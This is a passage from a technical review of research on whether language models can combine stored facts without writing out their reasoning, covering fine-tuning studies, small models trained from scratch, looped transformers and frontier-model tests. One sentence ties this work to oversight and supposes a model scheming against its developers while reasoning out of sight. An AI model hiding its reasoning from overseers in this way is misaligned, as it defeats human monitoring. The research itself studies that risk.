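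Newer results on logical chains look even better, but they are weak evidence that models can follow a chain. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open models up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", and most were nearly perfect at every length. The correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% without following the chain. When the researchers added a contradiction and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, models without reasoning training scored close to zero. This drop is another reason to doubt the original scores, but it isn't a fair test of whether the models detected the contradiction, because the prompt hadn't told them to answer "Indeterminate" in such cases.

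Accuracy can fall slowly over a few hops on questions with real subject matter. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.9% at three hops, 85.2% at four and 82.2% at five. If each hop had failed independently at the rate implied by the three-hop score, accuracy would have fallen to 79% at five. Models can also reason over a lot of text. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, is 88.7%. Models are less reliable at chains of actions. In *VAKRA* (2026), they have to use the output of one software tool to choose and use the next, and every model except GPT-5.5 lost over 50% in accuracy as the chains grew longer.

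In the most demanding of these tests, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight reasoning models sets of logical rules and facts and asked whether a statement followed from them. A rule might be that someone may access a system if they have approval and training, with further rules for what counts as approval. Each condition can depend on several more, so the problems grow quickly with depth. Half the statements were provable, so guessing would score 50%.

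GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, remained highly accurate up to depth 16, where a typical problem contains about 2,450 rules and facts. At depth 20, with nearly 6,700, it still scored 67%. Claude Opus 4.7 was similarly accurate up to depth 12, but most of the models scored close to chance beyond depth 10. They increasingly answered that statements were unprovable, whether or not they were. A model that correctly answered "unprovable" had not necessarily found the missing fact. Of GPT-5.5's 84 correct "unprovable" answers at depth 22, only 34 came with a reasoning summary that identified it.

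The length of the text and the depth of the question both contributed to the failures. In a follow-up with four open models, Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the text at about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth. Average accuracy fell from 86% when the answer was a single stated fact to 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99% on single facts with a much shorter text.

The models could use up to 64,000 tokens to write out their reasoning, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. A typical problem at depth 20 is about 46,000 tokens long, so these models can't have written out every step. A Prolog interpreter, a program that applies logical rules mechanically, solves the largest of these problems in about half a second.

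## Invented facts taught to existing models

When testers invent the facts, they know whether a model has seen the first and last items together, because they write all the text that contains them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did this with four existing models in *The Two-Hop Curse*, later revised as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught the models new facts by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a small amount of new text.

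Balesni and colleagues made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3. Each triplet yields two simple questions (in this example, who Russ's spouse is and where Hay was born) and one joined question (where Russ's spouse was born). The joined question has two example answers, one that gives the city immediately and one that writes out the steps first. The researchers produced 30 wordings of everything so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

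For 450 of the triplets, the training text included the joined questions with both kinds of answer, to give the models examples of combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, always in separate documents. That makes 68,580 training examples (450 × 4 × 30 plus 243 × 2 × 30). The test used the joined questions about those 243 triplets. Nothing in the training text directly connected the first person in each of them with the city, so a model could beat chance only by combining the two facts.

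All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on new questions that combined these facts when they wrote out the steps, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance.

Accuracy alone could miss a partial success, because a model might raise the probability of "Showing" from one in a hundred to one in ten and still rank another city first. So Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss of the two open models, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was nearly the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled at random among the questions, which means the models gave the right city about as much probability as some other couple's city.

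The models had probably done more than memorise the single facts by rote, because in the written answers they had to produce both facts in response to a question they had never seen. The test of the single facts is weaker evidence, since it reused questions from training.

### Two repairs that failed

Balesni and colleagues forced the models to store the spouse facts in earlier layers than the birthplace facts, so that the two lookups could happen in the right order. The models still failed to combine the facts, so bad ordering can't have been the only problem.

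They then tried to make the model form the bridge entity internally by adding a training objective that rewarded it for representing Hay in its hidden state while it processed a question about Russ's spouse. One version rewarded hidden states that the logit lens would decode as "Hay". The other rewarded hidden states that resembled the word's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for "Hay" when it enters the network.

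Neither version helped. The models met the extra objective perfectly on the questions they practised, but on new questions they were close to chance at forming the right name. They had apparently memorised the name for each practised question instead of learning to look up the spouse. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that did form "Hay" would go on to find Showing. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the objective didn't reward the model for using the name in a second lookup.

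### Where combining worked

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, but it may not have been combining them. Training on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing teaches the model to predict the city directly from the first name, without going through Russ's partner, Hay. Inserting sentences about the couple's height and love of climbing between the two facts made little difference. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and inserting facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

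Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. This task is easier because the model can read both facts in the prompt instead of retrieving them from its weights.

The most informative success came when models combined an invented fact with a natural one, meaning one learned in their original training (pretraining). Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people with real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and the model was then asked who created her favourite language. The fine-tuning text didn't mention Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model had to recall him from pretraining.

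Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, but it answered only roughly 20% of the questions that combined the two when it didn't write out its steps. A model that combined facts perfectly would have scored about 64%, so Llama reached a little under a third of that. Nadia is invented, so no earlier text could have linked her with Odersky. Early trials also suggested that the contrast with the invented couples wasn't due to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases.

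The idea for this test came from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024). They tried the new fact as each of the two hops. They taught OLMo 7B that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked what language people in his city speak. Separately, they taught it that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. In both cases, the model ranked the right answer at or near the top of a list of candidates. Ranking candidates is easier than producing an answer, but the result shows that a new fact can serve as either hop if the other fact is natural.

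### Why the title changed

In the original paper, Balesni and colleagues called the models' performance a "complete failure to compose separately learned facts" and conjectured that it might be a fundamental limitation of language models. As supporting evidence, they reported tests of nine leading models of the time on real-world questions that Biran and colleagues had collected. Without written reasoning, these models answered no questions correctly in more than half of the categories.

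The 20% score with half-invented pairs contradicted the conjecture. Balesni and colleagues added a notice advising readers not to build on the paper until it was revised, and later dropped the word "curse" from the title. Results from newer models have weakened the conjecture further. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions about natural facts, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

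In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues warn against generalising from either result alone. Models' failure with the invented couples may be an artefact of teaching facts in a way that differs from ordinary training, so it doesn't show that models can't combine facts internally. Nor do good scores on real questions establish a general ability, since the facts may have appeared together in the training data. Balesni and colleagues also doubt that trivia is a good stand-in for the hidden reasoning that matters for oversight, because a model scheming against its developers might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt.

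### Facts that work in only one direction

The word "curse" alluded to *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on a statement in one direction often can't use it in the other. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" might fail to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?"

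The cause seems to be that most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, so a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, the reverse question requires the model to produce A after B, which the sentence doesn't directly reinforce. Researchers have found this failure with facts learned in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning.

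Training a model to predict words from the text on both sides reduces the problem. Masked diffusion models, for example, learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared such methods on four sets of reversal questions and found that the methods worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the first item as well as the second. The two directions looked like separate entries inside the models, so the methods appear to teach the reverse as a second fact rather than make one fact readable in both directions.

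### Why natural and invented facts might differ

Balesni and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first fact and the subject of the second. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to form a hidden state that makes it write "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to start a lookup from the hidden state it has after reading "Hay". These two states may differ, in which case the model can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model reads the name it has just written.

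They acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation. The model also learned "Scala" as a word to write after Nadia's name, yet it could sometimes go on to Odersky. This difference between Scala and Hay remains unexplained.

One obvious difference is that Hay appears in only two facts, however many times the training text rephrases them, whereas a real programming language appears in all kinds of sentences, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer. Studies of small models trained from scratch suggest that this variety matters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) found that such models seem to store each fact twice, once for use as a first hop and once for use as a second. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that adding examples that map each bridge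 entity to itself was enough to restore the ability to combine facts.

However, not every fact needs practice in both positions. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo could use new facts about John Doe in either position, though its training had never included them in a two-hop question. Their explanation is that fine-tuning stores a fact in many layers at once, and that different copies serve different purposes. To test this, they froze some of the layers during fine-tuning. The table shows the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop question, where 0 means it always came first.

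| Layers that could not change | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no learning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

With the early layers fixed, the model could use a new fact as the second hop but hardly as the first, and with the late layers fixed, the reverse was true. It recalled the single facts perfectly in both cases, so direct questions about them would not have revealed the difference.

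Even a fact stored in the right place is useful only if the rest of the network can use it. Feng and colleagues propose that models learn to use stored facts when their pretraining data includes a consequence of a fact they have already learned. They tested this with made-up relations. For example, they assigned the tiger to Tokyo, so if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. Models that learned the "dax" facts before or alongside their consequences could later make the same kind of inference about new people. Models that learned all the consequences first did much worse, although they had memorised the same material.

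The 450 worked examples didn't teach the same skill to the models that learned about Russ and Hay. A likely reason is that Feng and colleagues changed only the people between practice and test. Tokyo still went with the tiger, so the model could reuse a conversion it had practised. In the test on invented couples, neither fact had appeared in a joined question before, and the model had never practised going from Hay to another fact.

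*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers the most direct evidence for a mismatch between the two roles of the bridge entity. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches a model to output an entity's name, but the second lookup needs the hidden state the model has after reading about that entity. Shi recorded the original model's hidden state at the real entity's name in a neutral sentence like "This is about Scala". During fine-tuning, an added objective pushed the hidden state at the end of a phrase like "Nadia's favourite programming language" towards the recorded one. The training text contained no two-hop questions.

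Shi tried this on the half-invented pairs from Balesni and colleagues, using 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the new objective. Even when the question named the real entity, the model answered only 67%, so the new objective achieved about three quarters of what was possible. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 11% to 41%, out of a possible 66%. The two objectives that Balesni and colleagues used gave Llama at most 22%. Shi thinks they targeted the wrong states, since one used the word to be written and the other used the raw input before the model had processed it.

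These results suggest that the second lookup was mostly working but had been getting the wrong input. But they apply only where the bridge entity is real, because the method copies the model's existing representation of Scala, and the model has none of Hay as a person. To the model, the word means only dried grass (or perhaps a surname), and "Showing" isn't a place name. These prior meanings may have made the invented couples harder than invented facts need to be. A model might do better if it first learned many varied facts about Hay.

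Natural facts aren't all equally usable either. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish "active" facts, which a model can build on, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and taught models that Paris goes with the crab without explaining the rule. Then they checked whether the models matched other European places, such as Munich, with the crab. They ran this kind of experiment on 70 relations in 11 models.

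The best predictor of success was how easily a simple classifier could read the original fact from the model's hidden state before fine-tuning. The classifier only takes weighted sums of the numbers in that state, so it succeeds when the information is arranged simply. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy correlated with the model's later success at between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the subjects appeared in training text and the size of the relation. The classifier also helped predict mistakes. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, the continent matching that animal was more often among the classifier's top guesses than among the model's own. Mehri and Schütze tested only facts from pretraining, so it is unknown whether the facts about Russ and Hay were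 inert for the same reason.

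## Small models trained from scratch

Researchers who fine-tune an existing model don't fully know what its original training taught it. If they instead train a small model from scratch on invented facts, they know every example it learned from. The results are easier to interpret but less realistic, because these models are tiny compared with commercial ones and many learn strings of arbitrary symbols instead of sentences.

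In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) designed the setup that most later studies copy. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The training data included every fact on its own, along with two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts. Those facts can be called practised, because they also appear as steps in a longer question. The other 5%, which appear only on their own, are isolated.

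Wang and colleagues' eight-layer model had memorised its training answers after about 14,000 steps. It answered over 99% of the training questions correctly, but at most 9% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of these new questions, a delayed jump known as grokking. It never improved on two-hop questions about isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

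The proposed explanation for the jump is that combining facts takes less storage than memorising answers. In one run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for each practised fact. A model that memorised everything would have to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, while one that combined facts would need at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training included a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the jump came sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact, and at 18 per fact the delay almost disappeared. Adding more entities at the same ratio made little difference.

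The same explanation accounts for the model's failure to combine the isolated facts. Wang and colleagues traced the computation and found that the lower layers looked up the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second hop. If a fact is never used as a second hop during training, nothing leads the model to store a copy there.

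A different task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities, for instance by age, and these models did succeed with isolated facts. A comparison needs two lookups, but neither depends on the other, so the model can do both in its lower layers and needs only one copy of each fact. The small models had trouble only when one lookup depended on the result of another. The failures on long chains of dates must have another cause, because no date in those questions depended on another date.

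### Which of the two facts needs practice

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were practised or both were isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues added the two mixed cases in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) used all four cases to work out what goes wrong inside the model.

In the August study, Zili Zhang, Yilin Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps. It answered nearly every new question in which both facts were practised. Later in training, it also learned to answer over 80% of the questions in which the first fact was isolated and the second was practised. But it scored close to zero when the second fact was isolated, whether or not the first was practised.

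Ye and colleagues had found the same asymmetry with a more targeted test. They removed every training question that used certain facts as a second hop, but kept questions that used those facts as a first hop. The model then failed new questions that needed those facts as a second hop, and did as well as before on everything else.

In the memorising phase, the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions, even though it could already find the bridge entity. Using the logit lens, Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the hidden state 92% of the time for practised facts.

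### Passing on an answer versus looking one up

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single facts teaches a model's upper layers to output answers but not to look them up. For example, when the model learns that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, its lower layers use "Lennon" and "spouse" to find "Ono", and its upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. When the model is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", its lower layers find "Lennon", and its upper layers have to combine this with "spouse" to find "Ono". If the model has seen the fact about Ono only on its own, its upper layers have never done that lookup.

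They tested this in several ways:

- They replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the model increasingly gave the right answer after the swap, and its accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. The lower layers had learned to represent an entity in much the same way however the model reached it.
- They checked whether simple weighted sums could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect, which suggests that the answer was already there by layer 5. For two-hop questions it was clearly worse.
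- They blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 hardly affected single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking the lowest layers did the opposite.

These tests show where each lookup happens, but not that a missing lookup in the upper layers causes the failure. Zhang and colleagues showed this by giving the upper layers of the finished model extra training on the isolated facts. The input was the kind of hidden state that the lower layers produce for an entity and a relation, instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions about the isolated facts, yet accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had been failing. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

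In another version, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on all the facts using word embeddings. The model then answered nearly all questions that went from a practised fact to an isolated one. But its score on questions that went from an isolated fact to a practised one fell from over 80% to about 6%, and it answered only about 4% when both were isolated. The upper layers therefore need both a copy of the fact and the result of the first lookup in a form they can use. Shi found the same problem when fine-tuning Llama on half-invented pairs.

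### Does a model store each fact twice?

Johnston and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, tested the two-copies idea without looking inside the model. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits of information per parameter. If that is right, the amount a model of a given size learns should indicate how efficiently it stores facts.

They invented up to 250,000 people with 17 relations each, such as mother or boss, and a few other properties such as employer. Counting only the relations, there are 17 × 17 = 289 two-hop questions about each person. A model could answer them in three ways:

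| Method | Entries per person |
|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer | 289 |
| Store each fact twice, once for each hop | 34 |
| Store each fact once and use it for both hops | 17 |

The models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters. When they had to answer directly, the amount they learned matched storing two copies of the facts much better than either alternative. When they could write out the intermediate name, the amount matched storing one copy. Written reasoning therefore seems to save storage as well as get around the order of the layers.

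The results matched the theory only roughly. Even on single facts, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the curves for two-hop questions bent in ways the theory doesn't predict. A second test gave firmer support. Johnston and colleagues withheld seven different elements from the two-hop training questions, such as a particular relation or a particular pairing of person and relation. A model with two separate copies of the facts should answer correctly when only the complete question is new, but fail when it has never seen one of the facts in the position the question requires. The models that answered directly did this in all seven cases.

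Johnston and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to find the intermediate person in the hidden states. The classifiers found this person no more easily in models that seemed to combine facts than in models that seemed to have memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues could read the intermediate entity in their models, and the disagreement may come from the method or the data.

### Running the same layers twice

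If the problem is that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, one solution is to let them share the copy in the lower layers. A looped transformer does this by passing its hidden states through the same layers more than once. The first pass can find Lennon, and the second can look up Lennon's spouse using the weights that already store that fact.

Wang and colleagues had already tried this in 2024 by making the top four layers identical to the bottom four. The model began to answer two-hop questions about isolated facts, but it learned these much more slowly than questions about practised facts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with all four kinds of question, and also with real facts from Wikidata.

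| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model | Looped model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | about 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 0% | 84% | 66% |

An appendix gives lower figures for a looped model on questions that start from an isolated fact: about 80% if the second fact is practised and 60% if it isn't. Deeper looped models did better, so the two sets of figures may come from models of different depths. By either set, looping repaired most of the failure.

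The looped model also represented the bridge entity differently from the standard model. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's hidden state for this entity when it was found by the first lookup with the hidden state when the model read the entity's name. On a similarity scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the looped model scored 0.81 and the standard model scored about 0.

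Looping doesn't always work. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped model that had found the bridge entity before its second pass but still made many mistakes, especially on facts that weren't in its two-hop training examples. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that a plain looped model never got more than 1.2% of such questions right. Zhang and Chen's training data had only two or four two-hop examples per fact, compared with 7.2 for Zili Zhang and colleagues and 12.6 for Wang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen attribute the failure to the form in which the second pass receives the bridge entity.

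Zhang and Chen therefore built a looped model that turns the result of the first pass back into an ordinary word embedding before the second pass. This is close to writing the name down and reading it again, but without the name appearing in the output. Two of their three versions answered almost all the questions, even those about entities that had never been a bridge in training.

That success depended on how they trained the model. Most of these studies train a model to predict only the answer, whereas a real language model learns to predict every word. When Zhang and Chen trained on every word, the accuracy of their best version rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell in most runs, ending anywhere between 14% and 86%. The decline arose in the second hop, and the model could still recall both facts throughout. Training on every word can apparently undo a model's ability to combine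 facts it still remembers.

### Changing the training text instead

Another approach is to keep the standard architecture and change the training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used Wang and colleagues' setup with 200 entities and showed the model each single fact a second time. In the repeated version, a meaningless placeholder moved the relation to the second relation's position in a two-hop question. They added no two-hop questions about isolated facts.

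The model then answered essentially all two-hop questions about isolated facts, while the same model trained without the extra format answered almost none. The method worked only if practised facts also appeared in the new format. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in it, the model improved only partly. Without any two-hop training questions, the model couldn't combine even the practised facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the two-hop questions to the new format, so that the model handles isolated facts in the same way as practised ones.

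This result qualifies the earlier ones. A standard transformer can use a fact as a second hop even if its training data never included that fact in a two-hop question, provided that the data included the fact in a suitable position and the model was trained to combine other facts. But the suitable position was clear in this experiment because every question had the same three-part form, and ordinary sentences have no such fixed positions.

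*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026) uses training data closer to ordinary text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birthday, university, employer and three other details. Each person also had a friend and an enemy, so the researchers could ask, for example, when someone's friend was born. They divided the people into two groups, with no friendships or enmities between the groups. The training text included biographies for both groups, but statements combining two facts for only one.

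They tried nine formats for the additional text, some written as sentences and some as structured data. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people in the first group and tested them on the rest. The following results are for five of the formats.

| Additional text about the first group | First group, two hops | Second group, one hop | Second group, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
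| Single facts as structured data | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences that give the friend's name | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Structured data that leaves out the friend's name | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Sentences and structured data, with and without the name | 76% | 82% | 1% |

For the second group, two-hop accuracy was 1% or 2% in all nine formats. The often-quoted 97% accuracy on single facts doesn't apply to every format, because some of the additional text crowded out the biographies and reduced the group's score to as little as 37%. But forgetting can't explain the two-hop result, because a model with 37% accuracy on each fact would still get both right about 14% of the time if the errors were independent.

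The 76% for the first group is harder to interpret. The formats that helped all included statements linking a person directly to a detail about their friend, without naming the friend. A model could learn this as one more fact about the person and recall it later without combining anything. Two other results fit this explanation. Statements that spelled out both steps didn't help by themselves, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

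The design also can't show which hop caused the problem. Everyone in the second group had friends and enemies only within that group, so both facts in every question were isolated, which is the hardest of the four cases in the August study. The model might have done better if someone in the second group had a friend in the first.

### More hops and more training

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn to answer them directly, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers they needed grew linearly. The number of possible questions also grows exponentially. If every entity has 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop questions about each entity, 8,000 with three hops and 160,000 with four. Presenting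 the training data as a curriculum reduced the amount needed but didn't remove the problem.

Ordinary text may not contain enough examples for a model to learn to combine even two facts. Zhang and colleagues say that grokking in Wang and colleagues' setup requires at least about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact. They cite an estimate of only about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. For their own test on real facts, they had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people.

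The largest models trained from scratch in this line of work had up to 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 of them on one to two trillion tokens of filtered web text, then tested them on what he calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of the second three.

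Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Most models scored within five points of that, although they were almost perfect when the prompt stated the year. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text.

This failure differs from those in the smaller models. All the facts were in the prompt, so the model didn't need a stored copy in any layer. It lacked the more general skill of using the result of one lookup to start another. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn this, and recommends putting simple two-hop examples into the training text early on. He tested the models before the further training that turns them into assistants, so the results may understate what the finished assistants can do.

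### From small models to large ones

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models wouldn't change their conclusion. They give three reasons, which aren't equally good.

In one direct test, models trained from scratch did no better at combining facts as they grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters. That is only a sixfold increase, and the largest model is less than a tenth the size of Allen-Zhu's. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models learned in fewer steps but failed on the same questions. Both results make it unlikely that the small models failed simply for lack of capacity. Neither rules out a change at a much larger scale, such as the slight improvement that Allen-Zhu saw only at 8 billion parameters.

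They also point out that Press and colleagues found a compositionality gap in GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters. This is weak support, because GPT-3 failed on only some of the questions whose parts it knew, while the small models failed on nearly all of them. Nobody checked which of GPT-3's facts had appeared together in its training text. The gap has also since narrowed in some larger models, as the results for Llama 3 and Gemini 3 Pro show.

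Karmim and colleagues mainly argue that if the training text never uses a person in a combined statement, "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal". But other small models combined facts without this kind of exposure, so it isn't always necessary. Looped models succeeded because of their architecture, and Venuto and Venuto's model succeeded because of where the single facts appeared. Larger models also usually learn from more text, and more varied text, so a real person is likely to appear in many positions and combinations. Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that related facts occurring together in long documents might substitute for explicit two-hop statements.

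The experiments on fine-tuned models are a more direct check because the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Several results fit the pattern from the small models. Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of Nadia's favourite programming language. The second fact, who created the language, came from its original training, where it might have been combined with other facts. Llama 3 couldn't name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, where the second fact was new and always appeared alone.

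In Feng and colleagues' experiment, however, OLMo could use a new fact about the mayor of Tokyo as a second hop, although it had never seen that fact in a two-hop question. The small models almost always failed when the second hop was such an isolated fact. OLMo only had to rank candidates, which may explain part of the difference. The rest may come from pretraining, where OLMo could have learned to use new facts in ways that a model trained only on symbols never learns.

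So the experiments on small models reveal a real cause of failure, which probably matters most for facts that a large model has seen only in isolation, such as a recent appointment or an obscure person's employer. They can't show how many of a large model's facts this applies to. Yang and colleagues' check of OLMo's published training text didn't settle the question, because it didn't look for documents that used the second fact as the last step from a different starting point, the kind of practice that made the difference in the small models. The architecture of large models may also be changing, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses some form of looping.

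## Frontier models answering without written reasoning

Large commercial models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. The two-hop scores quoted earlier, 9.7% for GPT-4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, come from tests that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published in January 2026.

Greenblatt's questions link facts through numbers. In one, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Others use someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives to identify an element, an Oscar winner or a state by the order in which it joined the union. A three-hop question then asks for the state's flower or the winner's year of birth. A four-hop question might instead use the day of the month on which the winner was born as a second number to identify an element.

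Shortcuts are unlikely because rubidium has nothing to do with literature, so few texts will mention it alongside the prizewinner. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate steps. He left out descriptions that are almost names, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. People use that description so often that a model hardly needs a separate step to identify him, so a question about his birthday is closer to one hop than two. Greenblatt relied on the design of the questions to avoid shortcuts, whereas Yang and colleagues had searched billions of documents for them.

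The table gives the share of questions that each of two of the models answered correctly, with and without "filler", which is meaningless text added after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored 3.9% on three-hop questions, and every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models didn't always do better; for example, Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

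In SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 answered only about 6% of the questions whose hidden step was a year. Gemini answered 60% of Greenblatt's questions, many of which also run through a year, so this weakness seems to have shrunk a good deal. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SOCRATES counted only questions where the model knew both facts, while Greenblatt counted all questions, including any where the model lacked a fact. When he kept only the facts he thought were better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively attributes this to Gemini being unusually good at remembering who won awards.

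Missing facts don't easily explain the collapse at four hops. If Gemini's score had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would still have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions. Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt, as tables listing every possible answer to each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it can do four lookups in a row, at least when each one only requires matching text in the prompt. Having to retrieve the facts from its weights limits it to fewer, which fits the idea that each fact has to be stored in a later layer than the one before.

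### What filler does

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. They hold no information about the answer, but the model computes a hidden state for each one, which allows more computation before it answers. Filler doesn't add layers to the network, so lookups that depend on each other still have to happen in successive layers. Filler may help because the model attempts the same lookups at many positions, so that a failure at one no longer makes the answer wrong.

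Repeating the question several times helped about as much, but perhaps for a different reason. In "who won the prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium", the prize comes before the atomic number, which the model has to find first. By the second copy, the model has already processed the whole question.

Gemini's scores are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the beginning of the model's reply himself, showing it 20 example questions with immediate answers, and marking a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He accessed Gemini through an intermediary service, OpenRouter, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned but OpenRouter didn't return the reasoning, which would inflate the scores. The awkward setup could also have lowered them.

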